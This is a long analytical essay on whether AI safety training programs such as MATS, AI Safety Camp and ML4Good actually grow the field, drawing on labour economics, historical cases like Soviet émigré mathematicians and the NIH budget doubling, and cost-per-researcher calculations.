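Even people who wanted better evidence disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One commenter called it "a bit savage" that a lottery could shut out the best applicant at a crucial point in their career. Another replied that when a program has twice as many good applicants as places, their ranking is mostly noise. If everyone knows the rules beforehand, a lottery treats them no worse than the present system, and the program could give those who lose a certificate showing they had qualified. Both Kidd's worry about weaker cohorts and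 the argument about fairness depend on how well anyone can tell good applicants from slightly better ones.

### How well can anyone predict who will succeed?

Some relevant evidence comes from one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The rater scored each person's promise on a ten-point scale, both as it first seemed and as it seemed later. The average score rose by only 0.05 points, so the rater's first impressions had not been too generous or too harsh overall. But individual scores changed considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two researchers who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

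If two applicants' first ratings differ by one point, and later changes follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other, the difference between their later ratings has a standard deviation of 1.37 × √2, or about 1.9 points. The lower-rated applicant would then overtake the other about 30% of the time. If their first ratings differed by three points, this would happen only about 6% of the time. On these figures, a selector can usually tell a strong applicant from a weak one but does little better than chance when choosing between two applicants just either side of the cutoff.

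These ratings are inconclusive because the same researcher gave both scores, and later events may have changed how that researcher remembered the first impression. Someone else's later score would probably have agreed less with the first. On the other hand, this group had presumably already passed several stages of selection, and people who are all fairly good are harder to rank than a full pool of applicants.

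By contrast, the person from ML4Good, who had rated hundreds of candidates, could not think of an accepted participant rated in the bottom 10% who had gone on to be among the best 10% during and after the program. If the ratings were worthless, one in ten of those low-rated participants should have done so, and with a dozen bootcamps a year there would have been a few cases by now. So the ratings probably contain some information. But staff who expect little of someone may give them less help or fail to notice how well they are doing.

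If selectors can't tell the last person accepted from the first person rejected, mentors would lose almost nothing from a lottery between them, and a simple comparison of applicants just above and just below the cutoff would have almost no selection bias. If selectors can tell them apart, the lottery would do some harm and the comparison would overstate the program's effect. A program that tells rejected applicants the cutoff is close to arbitrary can't consistently oppose an experiment on the grounds that the cutoff is precise.

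### The argument from exceptional fellows

The best objection to a near-miss study is that it covers only people near the cutoff, so we would learn almost nothing from it about the top participants, for whom the program exists. The person from ML4Good expects the three best participants in a cohort of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. The bootcamp takes the others mainly because it can't be sure who the top three will be, and because extra places cost little.

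The auditor replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. They may do a lot of good, but little of it would be due to the program. The program's effect per person may even be largest for applicants near the admission cutoff.

Whether this reply works depends on how much the program raises each group's chance of entering the field. If three people have as much impact as the other 12 combined, the program adds more through whichever group's chance it raises by more percentage points. A bootcamp might raise the chance from 90% to 92% for a star and from 30% to 45% for an average participant, in which case the average participants would account for most of its value. But if it raised the stars' chance from 70% to 90%, the three of them would add more than the other 12 together, and the study would miss most of the benefit.

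The calculation also leaves out what the program does for people who would have entered the field anyway. Getting an outstanding researcher started a year early could be worth more than a mediocre researcher's whole career, particularly if the next few years matter most. The founders among MATS alumni mostly describe this kind of benefit. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, told MATS that something like Timaeus's research program would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. A founder of PRISM Eval reported a gain of over six months. Marius Hobbhahn made a stronger claim about Apollo Research, as did a founder of Cadenza Labs, who said that "probably no version" of Cadenza would have happened without MATS. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation, so there may be dozens of such cases.

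A trial would need thousands of participants to measure such rare successes, but an evaluator could still check the founders' accounts. The evaluator could find out whether the founders had discussed the idea with anyone or applied for money before the fellowship, and whether they met their co-founders there. The closest thing to a comparison group would be the top-ranked applicants who turned down an offer. Most of them probably declined because they had something better to do, so the comparison would tend to make the fellowship look less effective than it is.

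The objection also holds only if selectors can recognise exceptional people in advance and place them safely above the cutoff. The 60 ratings give some reason to doubt that, since one of the two strongest researchers had first seemed below average. Programs that now reject more than nine applicants in ten have probably turned away a few people like that. A program could check how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected became outstanding researchers anyway.

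## Does a larger supply of trained people make a research field grow?

Suppose a fellowship leads 100 people who would have done something else to want jobs in a small research field, and makes them able to do good work there. The field grows by 100 people if employers had that many vacancies they could not fill, and does not grow if displacement is complete, meaning that every fellow who is hired takes a job someone else would have filled.

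Most labour markets fall between these extremes because pay adjusts. When more people want the same jobs, pay falls, some employers hire more, and some people go elsewhere. Let *a* be the number of posts that employers add when yearly pay falls by $1,000, and *b* the number of people who leave the field, or never join it, when that happens. If a program adds *s* qualified people, pay falls by *s* ÷ (*a* + *b*) thousand dollars, and

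growth of the field = *s* × *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 30 and *b* is 10, then 100 newcomers lower pay by $2,500, employers add 75 posts, and 25 people leave, so displacement cancels a quarter of the gain. If the number of posts is fixed, *a* is zero and displacement cancels all of the gain.

A funder could pay for new posts instead of training. These posts raise pay, which draws people into the field but leads other employers to cut jobs, so *g* new posts enlarge the field by *g* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). With the same numbers, 100 funded posts add only 25 researchers. In this simple model, the less new posts enlarge the field, the more training does.

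Universities and nonprofits often set pay by a fixed scale or the size of a grant, so a surplus of applicants leads to more rejections instead of lower pay. Employers still benefit from having more people to choose from. If ability follows a bell curve and an employer can always spot the best applicant, going from 10 applicants to 20 raises the expected ability of the person hired by about a third of a standard deviation. If the employer's assessments correlate with ability at only 0.5, the gain is half as large. A program that adds applicants can therefore slightly improve the quality of a field's hires without increasing their number.

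Junior researchers also need supervision. A field with money and willing applicants can still be unable to grow if its experienced researchers have no time to guide newcomers.

### Research money that went into pay

Shortages of scientists have sometimes limited the effect of research funding in the United States. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely related to defence. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists, so part of any increase in spending goes to paying the same people more.

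Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of what federal research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high because they count higher pay for scientists as more research. Firms without federal money also have to pay more for scientists, so they do less research of their own.

In such a market, training more scientists would let the same funding pay for more research. But the result applies mainly to the short run, since higher pay should eventually attract more people. How long that takes depends on the field. A country cannot produce an experienced aeronautical engineer in a year, whereas a good programmer may be able to start useful work in AI safety after a few months of training. Training someone to lead a research team takes much longer.

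### Soviet mathematicians in America

In the early 1990s, American mathematics had many able people and few posts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) examines what happened to the American mathematicians who were already there.

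Between 1992 and 2008, the newcomers published on average 20 more papers each than American mathematicians did. But the number of faculty posts hardly changed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the leading departments shrank slightly. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991, and the American Mathematical Society named competition from recent immigrants as a leading cause.

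Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in isolation from each other for decades and specialised in different subjects. For example, Soviet mathematicians published more than Americans on integral equations but very little on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet ones to those whose subjects did not. They used the Americans' earlier careers to predict how much each group would publish between 1992 and 1999.

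| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans with moderate overlap | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans who competed most directly with the émigrés published about a fifth less than predicted. Many moved to less productive universities or stopped publishing. Even counting the émigrés' papers, the total number of papers was slightly lower than predicted, though the difference could be due to chance.

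These figures suggest complete displacement, but a second calculation suggests it was partial. It estimates what Americans would have published from 1992 to 2008 if the émigrés had never come. Americans published about 149 fewer papers a year than this estimate, while the émigrés published 433, so displacement offset about a third of the gain. The net increase of 284 papers a year has a 95% confidence interval of about −40 to +610, which includes both no growth and no displacement. Borjas and Doran are right that there is no evidence of a large increase, but their data do not rule out a useful one.

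Competition for limited journal space also contributed to the losses, because Soviet mathematicians who stayed at home could now publish freely in Western journals. Competition for jobs probably mattered too, since the losses were larger in countries that received more émigrés.

The émigrés brought new ideas as well as competition. A Soviet visitor helped Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Students with an émigré adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had such an adviser, and students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style mathematics did worse than before. Borjas and Doran estimate that the average student was slightly worse off overall.

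Few fellowships produce people as accomplished as the émigrés, so a fellowship that sent graduates into a field with a fixed number of jobs would be unlikely to do better. Extra jobs would have helped American mathematics in 1992 much more than extra doctorates. Unlike mathematics, AI safety has had quickly growing funding, so employers can create jobs when good people appear.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

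More funding for a field does not necessarily create lasting jobs for the people it trains. The US government doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then let inflation reduce its real value by about 11% by 2007. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used this episode to work out how a government should expand research.

An American biomedical laboratory usually has one senior scientist, who wins the grants, and several graduate students and postdocs, who do most of the experiments. When the money arrived, senior scientists hired more postdocs, many of them from abroad, but the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected that no more than 20 to 30% of the larger group of postdocs in the 2000s would.

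The standard NIH grant, which lets a scientist run an independent laboratory, shows what this meant for newcomers.

| Applicants without an earlier NIH grant | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Grants awarded | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

Newcomers' chance of winning a grant did not improve even during the boom, because applications rose faster than grants. Three years after the boom ended, newcomers won fewer grants than before it began. NIH then made a special effort to help them, and the number of grants they won recovered to 1,663 in 2007.

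Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a formula for the number of researchers in a field:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*) × *K*ₜ₋₁.

Here *K*ₜ is the number of researchers in year *t*, *I*ₜ is the number who enter that year, and *δ* is the share who leave. A field of 1,000 people in which 5% leave each year needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 people in five years by adding a net 200 people a year, it needs 250 entrants in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 100 a year. Training programs that were the right size in the fifth year would then produce almost three graduates for every opening.

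Slower growth makes this drop smaller. Doubling the field over 20 years would take about 150 entrants in the last year, so the later fall to 100 would be much easier to manage. Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that disruption rises more than proportionally with speed, since building five laboratories at once is likely to cause more than five times the disruption of building one. People who expect the next few years to be decisive for AI may reasonably accept these problems, but many of them will fall on the trainees.

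It is unclear how much research the extra NIH money produced. Most scientists believed it sped up discovery, but the number of American biomedical papers grew no faster than before. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* also reports no dramatic increase in high-quality research. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and counting papers misses improvements in quality.

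Some of young scientists' difficulties also began before the doubling. The average age at which scientists won their first standard grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005, and Freeman and Van Reenen attribute this to a longer trend in how laboratories work. They recommend choosing a younger applicant over an equally good older one, because a grant produces both research and a more skilled researcher, and the younger person has more years to use the skill. A first independent grant gives a researcher both training and a post.

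### Persuading established scientists to change topic

A funder could pay experienced scientists to move into the field instead of training newcomers. The economist Kyle Myers studied NIH competitions that each set aside about $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019) estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before changing what they study by 30%, as measured by how much a new project differs from their earlier work. None of NIH's common grants is that large.

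When deciding whether to apply for a grant, scientists cared much more about how close the topic was to their own work than about the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as large an effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Winners did more research on the grant's topic than similar scientists who missed out, but Myers found that the difference faded after four or five years.

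Scientists who do move may also do less influential work at first. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply as it gets further from the researcher's earlier work. The pattern held across fields and career stages, and during the rush to study COVID-19. Some researchers may have changed direction because their earlier work was going badly, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a widespread pattern.

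These results favour reaching people before they specialise, because a student has no laboratory to rebuild and no reputation in another subject to give up. But the $4 million pays for research rather than going to the scientist personally, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concluded that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to outweigh the extra cost.

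Experienced recruits are also worth more to a field that lacks supervisors. A machine learning professor who moves into AI safety can bring a research group and start advising students at once. The move may cost less than a similar one in biomedicine, because much AI safety work uses the same methods and computers as other machine learning research. Nobody seems to have measured the cost, and Myers's figure would be a poor estimate of it.

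### Fields that philanthropists helped to build

Molecular biology is the best-known example of a field that grew with deliberate help. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932, wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. The foundation gave fellowships to young scientists. One of them, the physicist Max Delbrück, used his fellowship to move to the California Institute of Technology and take up genetics. The foundation also paid for equipment and supported established scientists for years at a time. A Rockefeller grant supported Max Perutz at Cambridge while he worked on the structure of haemoglobin.

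Delbrück's fellowship would have been worth much less if he had returned to an ordinary physics job. He could continue this new kind of work because universities employed people to do it, partly with the foundation's money. The foundation's fellowships, instruments and grants all supported the same line of research, so it is impossible to tell how much the field would have grown from the fellowships alone.

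Luke Muehlhauser looked for more general lessons in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. His cases include bioethics, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. In bioethics, research centres that opened around 1970 gave scholars somewhere to work, and new American rules on research with human subjects soon created demand for their advice. Conservative lawyers had a student network, the Federalist Society, but also foundations that paid for university programs and a Republican administration that offered jobs.

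In American geriatrics, by contrast, foundations have spent decades supporting the training of doctors who specialise in old age, but there are still too few of them. Many doctors choose other specialties because they usually pay more. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, attracted a lot of publicity. But the scientists who studied the effects of cold on living tissue were hostile to it, which made it hard for the subject to gain a place in universities.

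The cases are weak evidence that training works when someone also provides posts and respectable institutions, although that conclusion fits the economics. Historians write about molecular biology because it succeeded. If funders tried the same combination in ten subjects and nine remained obscure, a study of the tenth would make the combination look essential. Muehlhauser's less successful cases help, but measuring how often the approach works would require choosing fields by what funders did at the start, before knowing how those fields turned out.

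Academic posts can also follow a field's success instead of causing it. Universities are more likely to hire molecular biologists once they have made important discoveries. Historians disagree about how much credit the Rockefeller Foundation deserves. Several of the field's pioneers were refugees from Nazism who would have needed to find work abroad anyway.

### Graduates and jobs in AI safety

Estimates of the size of the AI safety field differ a lot. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy (489 people at 45 organisations). The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. This implies growth of about 40% a year, but the later estimate used updated data, so some of the increase may come from better counting.

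In spring 2026, people who run training programs estimated that the field had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. The field is very unlikely to have grown that much in a few months, so the larger estimate probably includes more academics, independent researchers and people who work on safety only part of the time.

Fellowships are expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026. To compare that with the number of jobs, suppose the field keeps growing by 40% a year and 10% of its workers leave each year, which is only a guess.

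| Size of the field | New posts | Replacements | Total openings in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 440 | 110 | 550 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |

Fellowship graduates outnumber openings in both cases, by about four to one in the first and three to two in the second. Competition is less severe than this because some people do several fellowships and others return to university. But many openings require experience or are outside research, and people who have never done a fellowship also apply. The programs' placement rates of around 80% come from years when they trained far fewer people, so graduates in 2026 may not do as well.

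Employers report shortages despite this apparent surplus. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, based on interviews and about three years of published posts and documents, found plenty of junior researchers but too few people to supervise them. It also found shortages of experienced operations staff, grantmakers, and people who understand both technology and policy. Computer security had few dedicated training programs, although nearly half of the jobs that AI companies had advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills.

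Both descriptions can be true, because most of the surplus applicants lack the experience needed for the jobs that are hardest to fill. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still leave places empty. Their staff may be right that too few applicants are good enough, but they may also be missing good people because they have little time for each of several thousand applications.

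Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They said a shortage of senior researchers made organisations very selective about junior ones. An organisation without spare supervisors will hire only people who can work independently from the start. Advances in AI have raised the standard further, because AI can now do some of the work that organisations used to give to beginners.

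If a field has 100 experienced researchers who can each supervise four juniors, it has room for 400 juniors. Once those places are filled, training another junior adds little, but one more experienced researcher makes room for four more. A research manager who is good with people but only average at research could have the same effect. In this example, teaching a few mid-career people to manage would enlarge the field more than training another large class of beginners.

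The shortage of supervisors is also a reason not to cut junior training too far, because today's juniors are the most likely source of supervisors in a few years. Closing a program now could worsen the shortage in 2030. This matters less to people who expect AI to transform research before then, and they have more reason to recruit experienced people from other fields.

Some jobs have requirements that a fellowship can't easily help graduates meet, so training more people may not fill them. Many policy posts are in Washington or Brussels, where some graduates cannot move, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

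Most of this evidence is employers' impressions. An employer who complains of a shortage may be offering too little money. Data on how long vacancies stay open, how many applicants pass work tests and what the successful ones earn would be more convincing. If junior research posts filled within a month while management posts stayed empty for a year despite good pay, funders would have a much better idea of whom to train.

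### Founders who create posts

These calculations all treat new people as applicants for jobs, but some become employers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes Marius Hobbhahn's account of how he came to found Apollo Research. In 2022 he began AI safety research alongside his doctorate, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He paused the doctorate and joined MATS early in 2023. There he concluded that deceptive AI was the most important problem and that nobody was developing tests for it.

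MATS gave Hobbhahn time to experiment and plan a research program, and he found some of Apollo's first staff there. His mentor Evan Hubinger and others encouraged him to start the organisation even though it might fail. Philanthropists then provided the starting capital. An evaluation that counted Hobbhahn as one placement would leave out everyone Apollo later hired.

A few founders can change the result for a whole program. Suppose 10 of a fellowship's 100 fellows become founders, in pairs, and each of their five organisations employs ten people, including the founders. The fellows then create 50 posts. If half the money would otherwise have paid for equally useful jobs elsewhere, the net gain is 25 posts. The 10% is MATS's own figure for founders among its alumni, and the other numbers are invented. Some new organisations also close or never hire anyone.

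Some trainees found organisations that create new posts, which weakens the case for limiting training to the number of vacancies. A program cannot predict which fellows will do this, and a person who seems surplus when applying for a junior post may turn out to be a good founder. But most research fellowships select people for research ability and teach them research skills. Programs that aim to create posts may do better to look for people who have already organised something, and to introduce them to possible co-founders and funders.

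Bergal goes further, arguing that many recent recruits at the larger AI safety organisations could do more good by starting field-building organisations or joining them early. The 80,000 Hours career guide also describes people who left promising research or policy careers and achieved more as field-builders. Both Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours have invested heavily in field-building and may remember the successes best. A field-building organisation that recruits another thousand beginners would also add to the competition for junior posts, whereas one that trains managers or brings in experienced scientists would help other organisations to hire.

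New organisations need money to carry out their plans and someone to assess those plans. The review of hiring needs found only a few dozen grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, too few for the amount of work. Until there are more, some founders will wait for funding even though the money is available.

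## What does an additional researcher cost, and does the investment pay off in time?

One founder who creates dozens of posts could justify a fellowship's whole budget, but most programs have to justify theirs with ordinary recruits. The price of an additional one follows from the formula for a field's growth:

cost per additional researcher = cost per participant ÷ [(*p₁* − *p₀*) × (1 − *d*)].

As before, *p₁* is the share of participants who enter the field with the program, *p₀* is the share who would have entered without it, and *d* is the displacement share.

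A hypothetical fellowship spends $40,000 on each fellow. Afterwards, 80% of fellows work in the field, but 60% would have done so anyway, and displacement cancels half of the gain. Each fellow adds (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.1 researchers, so an additional researcher costs $400,000. Dividing $40,000 by the 80% placement rate gives only $50,000, an eighth of the true cost.

The fellowship could know its spending and its placement rate exactly and still have little idea of the answer. With those two figures fixed, the cost per additional researcher depends on the other two like this:

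| Would have entered anyway | No displacement | Half displaced | 80% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| 70% | $400,000 | $800,000 | $2 million |
| 75% | $800,000 | $1.6 million | $4 million |

A program's budget also leaves out the research time that volunteer mentors give up and the other work that recruits would have done. In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader asked why somebody with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on risks from AI. Both points can be right, but the benefit of recruiting the doctors has to be weighed against what they would have achieved in public health.

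### The cost of an additional science degree

The American summer-program trial is one of the few studies that allow a calculation like this with a measured effect. Cohodes and colleagues report 2015 costs of about $15,000 per student for the six-week program and $2,000 for the one-week program. Each program raised the share of students earning STEM degrees by about 12 percentage points, which implies a cost per additional degree of roughly $125,000 for the six-week program and $17,000 for the one-week program.

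These figures are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the one-week program's effect runs from 1 to 22 points, which implies a cost between $9,000 and $200,000 per degree. For the six-week program, the top of the interval implies about $62,000, but the bottom is below zero, so the trial sets no upper limit on the cost. The researchers' alternative method gives estimates as low as 8 points for both programs, which would raise the cost per degree to about $25,000 for the one-week program and $190,000 for the six-week program.

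A smaller problem in the other direction is that the costs are per student while the effects are per offer, and about one student in seven turned the offer down. If unused places cost nothing, the two estimates fall to about $109,000 and $14,000.

Which program is the best value also depends on what the funder wants. The online program cost about $2,000 per student. That works out to around $70,000 per additional STEM degree, again with no upper limit on the estimate, but about $21,000 per additional graduate of an elite college.

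These costs are per additional STEM graduate, and not every graduate becomes a researcher. If one in twenty did, the invented rate used earlier, each additional researcher in some branch of science or engineering would cost about $330,000 through the one-week program and $2.5 million through the six-week program.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, seems far cheaper. In a funding appeal, it reported that it creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it receives. The figure comes from an outside assessment by Holton and Yagudin, which the camp commissioned for $10,000.

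Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants in three online camps. They found 21 who had published something related to AI after the camp but nothing before it, not counting the camp project itself. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. From this they estimated a conversion rate of 5 to 10%.

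The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. The combinations give these costs:

| Yearly budget | 10% become researchers because of the camp | 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The range in the funding appeal therefore consists of the two middle estimates, and the full range runs from $6,000 to $60,000.

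Even that range depends on the judgement that the camp caused all eight people to change course. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, some of whom would have started publishing anyway. If 5% of similar people would have made the same move without attending, the camp's effect would be about 3 percentage points, and each additional researcher would cost $20,000 to $100,000 before accounting for displacement.

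In a survey of participants from all the camps, four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the roughly 225 others would have said so, the rate is 1.6%, and the cost rises to between $37,000 and $187,000. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since some people who didn't reply probably did start because of the camp.

Holton expected to find that almost everyone was already heading for the field, and was surprised by how many had clearly changed direction. This finding carries some weight because Holton had no previous connection to the camp. The estimate also leaves out any benefit to people who already had research experience, though the camp may have helped some of them. The camp is probably a cheap way to find new researchers, but the cost per researcher is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

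### Models of student and professional programs

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, made a more ambitious attempt. It modeled programs for students and professionals, including several of its own, and measured their benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at their most productive. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

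For each participant, the models multiply the expected amount of research by weights for the person's role, ability, topic and productivity, then discount the result for delay and for the chance that the person leaves AI. A program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it. The last column below shows cost divided by benefit.

| Program | Cost | Estimated benefit in QARYs | Cost per QARY |
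|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for teenagers | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| University group | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Social event at a major conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
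| One year's funding for an exceptional scientist | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Five years' funding for an exceptional PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

On these figures, a party is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) explains the party's estimate. The costs imply roughly 300 guests, and the model aims to count everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Nobody measured whether any guest's research changed, so the paper assumes that the event would move each guest's later research very slightly towards safety. Over whole careers, with a professor counting as ten scientists, that assumed change adds up to about half a QARY per guest.

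The Center says most of its inputs came from staff or practitioners "following a short moment of thought", and it describes the results as a starting point for discussion. It also calculates that a program's estimated benefit could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about which research matters. For example, it estimates that the prize competition on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model, produces 26 QARYs. It estimates 490 QARYs for a hypothetical prize with a smaller budget for work on AI systems that avoid seeking power, mostly because it rates that topic ten times as relevant.

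The models are more useful for showing what a program would have to achieve. Atlas cost so much per student that it needed to change many careers, or a few extraordinary ones, to justify its cost, while a cheap event needs to change very few. But a cheap event is hard to repeat at the same price per new person, because a second party at the same conference would attract many of the same people. The metric also assigns no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a program that trained excellent policy staff would score zero.

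The discussion under the AI Safety Camp assessment shows how much such results depend on assumptions. One author assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten good years of work, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. A reader objected that the Center discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, which reduces ten years of work to about 4.5, and that it gives engineers much less weight than scientists. The author revised the figure to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve it. Together, these changes in assumptions lower the estimate by almost 90%, without any new data on the camp's participants.

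### Several programs, one researcher

Another reader of the assessment said they had left a job and started in alignment through AI Safety Camp, then took an online introductory course, attended MATS and did independent research on a grant. If all four steps were necessary, the camp, the course, MATS and the grantmaker could each correctly claim one additional researcher.

A bad investment can look good when two programs count the same researcher. Suppose a course and a fellowship each spend $150,000 for every researcher they produce, and no one becomes a researcher without both. A funder willing to pay $200,000 for an additional researcher would think each program worth funding, but together they cost $300,000 per researcher.

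Funders can also make the opposite mistake. If either of two similar fellowships would have been enough to bring somebody into the field, losing only one would have made no difference. But if a funder closed both for that reason, the field would lose the researcher.

Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) proposes using an idea from game theory to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a project when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The course and the fellowship each get credit for half a researcher, whether both are necessary or either would be enough.

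Sempere also applies the method to hiring. Suppose that an organisation has one post worth 100 units of impact and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. Removing one applicant loses nothing, because another would take the job, but removing the organisation loses all 100 units. The Shapley value is 75 units for the organisation and about 8 for each applicant. The organisation's share grows with the number of applicants, which fits the earlier evidence that training adds little where posts are scarce.

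However, the shares depend on who counts as a separate party. In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign, the cost per vaccination for a charity that sends reminders is $0.40 if the government counts as one body and $2.20 if it counts as ten. Shapley values also don't predict what will happen if a funder withdraws. If someone needed a course to become a researcher, closing it would lose the field that researcher, even if the course gets half the credit.

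The ordinary counterfactual is the right measure for a funder deciding on one grant while everyone else's plans are fixed. But a funder that pays for most of the programs a recruit passes through should divide their combined cost by the number of additional researchers they produce together. Coefficient Giving is roughly in that position, since it supports university groups, BlueDot and MATS.

Organisations can also agree in advance how to divide credit. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to charity, has set dollar values for 2025 to avoid counting the same impact twice. It and its partners credit themselves with $10,000 for the work that causes each new pledge, and it adds $5,000 for its own work with the donor afterwards. The amounts are somewhat arbitrary, but everyone can see how the credit was divided.

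Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested judging each program by how well it does its own part of the job and giving most of the money to the stage that is the bottleneck. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers replied that careers don't follow such neat stages. Some people do the camp more than once, and one person who had led a project came back the next year as a participant. Tracking individuals across all the programs would address both points, because evaluators could see the order in which people attended them.

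### Recruiting people or paying for research

According to the multiplier argument, a researcher who spends a little time recruiting one equally talented person for life almost doubles their own impact. Suppose a researcher with 30 working years left spends the first year recruiting, and a recruit needs another year of training. Each recruit then has 28 useful years ahead, so the year is well spent if it offers even a 1-in-28 chance of recruiting one additional equally talented researcher, which is easy to achieve.

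If only the next five years matter, the recruit has three useful years, so the recruiter needs to bring in at least a third of an additional researcher as productive as themselves. This figure must still be corrected for people who would have joined anyway and for displacement. If recruits are on average half as productive as the recruiter, the requirement doubles to two thirds. Many good organisers would also meet this requirement, but others would do more good by staying in research.

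A funder could instead pay for research directly. Holton and Yagudin estimated from one grantmaker's records that supporting an AI safety researcher cost about $80,000 a year. At that rate, the $400,000 that the hypothetical fellowship spends per additional researcher would support an existing researcher for five years.

Whether recruiting is worth it then depends on who pays the recruit's salary. If an AI company or a government pays it, the funder gets ten years of work for $400,000, or $40,000 a year, which is half the cost of supporting an existing researcher. If the recruit stays only five years, the cost rises to $80,000 a year, the same as supporting an existing researcher, and if they stay two, it rises to $200,000 a year. If the funder must also pay the salary, recruiting makes sense only when no equally good researcher is already available to hire.

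Holton and Yagudin tentatively concluded that creating a researcher does slightly more good than funding a typical AI safety project. Kidd objected to the comparison because a field must produce good researchers before it can fund them, and he thought that training and mentorship were scarcer than money. The argument for recruiting gets stronger as funding grows. One commenter on Bergal's essay expected donors from Anthropic to bring much more money into the field soon, making good people and projects scarcer relative to money. But if the main shortage is of mentors, a program that adds beginners will make that shortage worse.

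In 2021 Bergal split her time evenly between grants for technical research and grants for field-building, and came to think that the field-building grants did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She now sees much better opportunities in technical research than there were then, and says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. She has experience with both, but she chose field-building and runs grants in it, which may bias her opinion.

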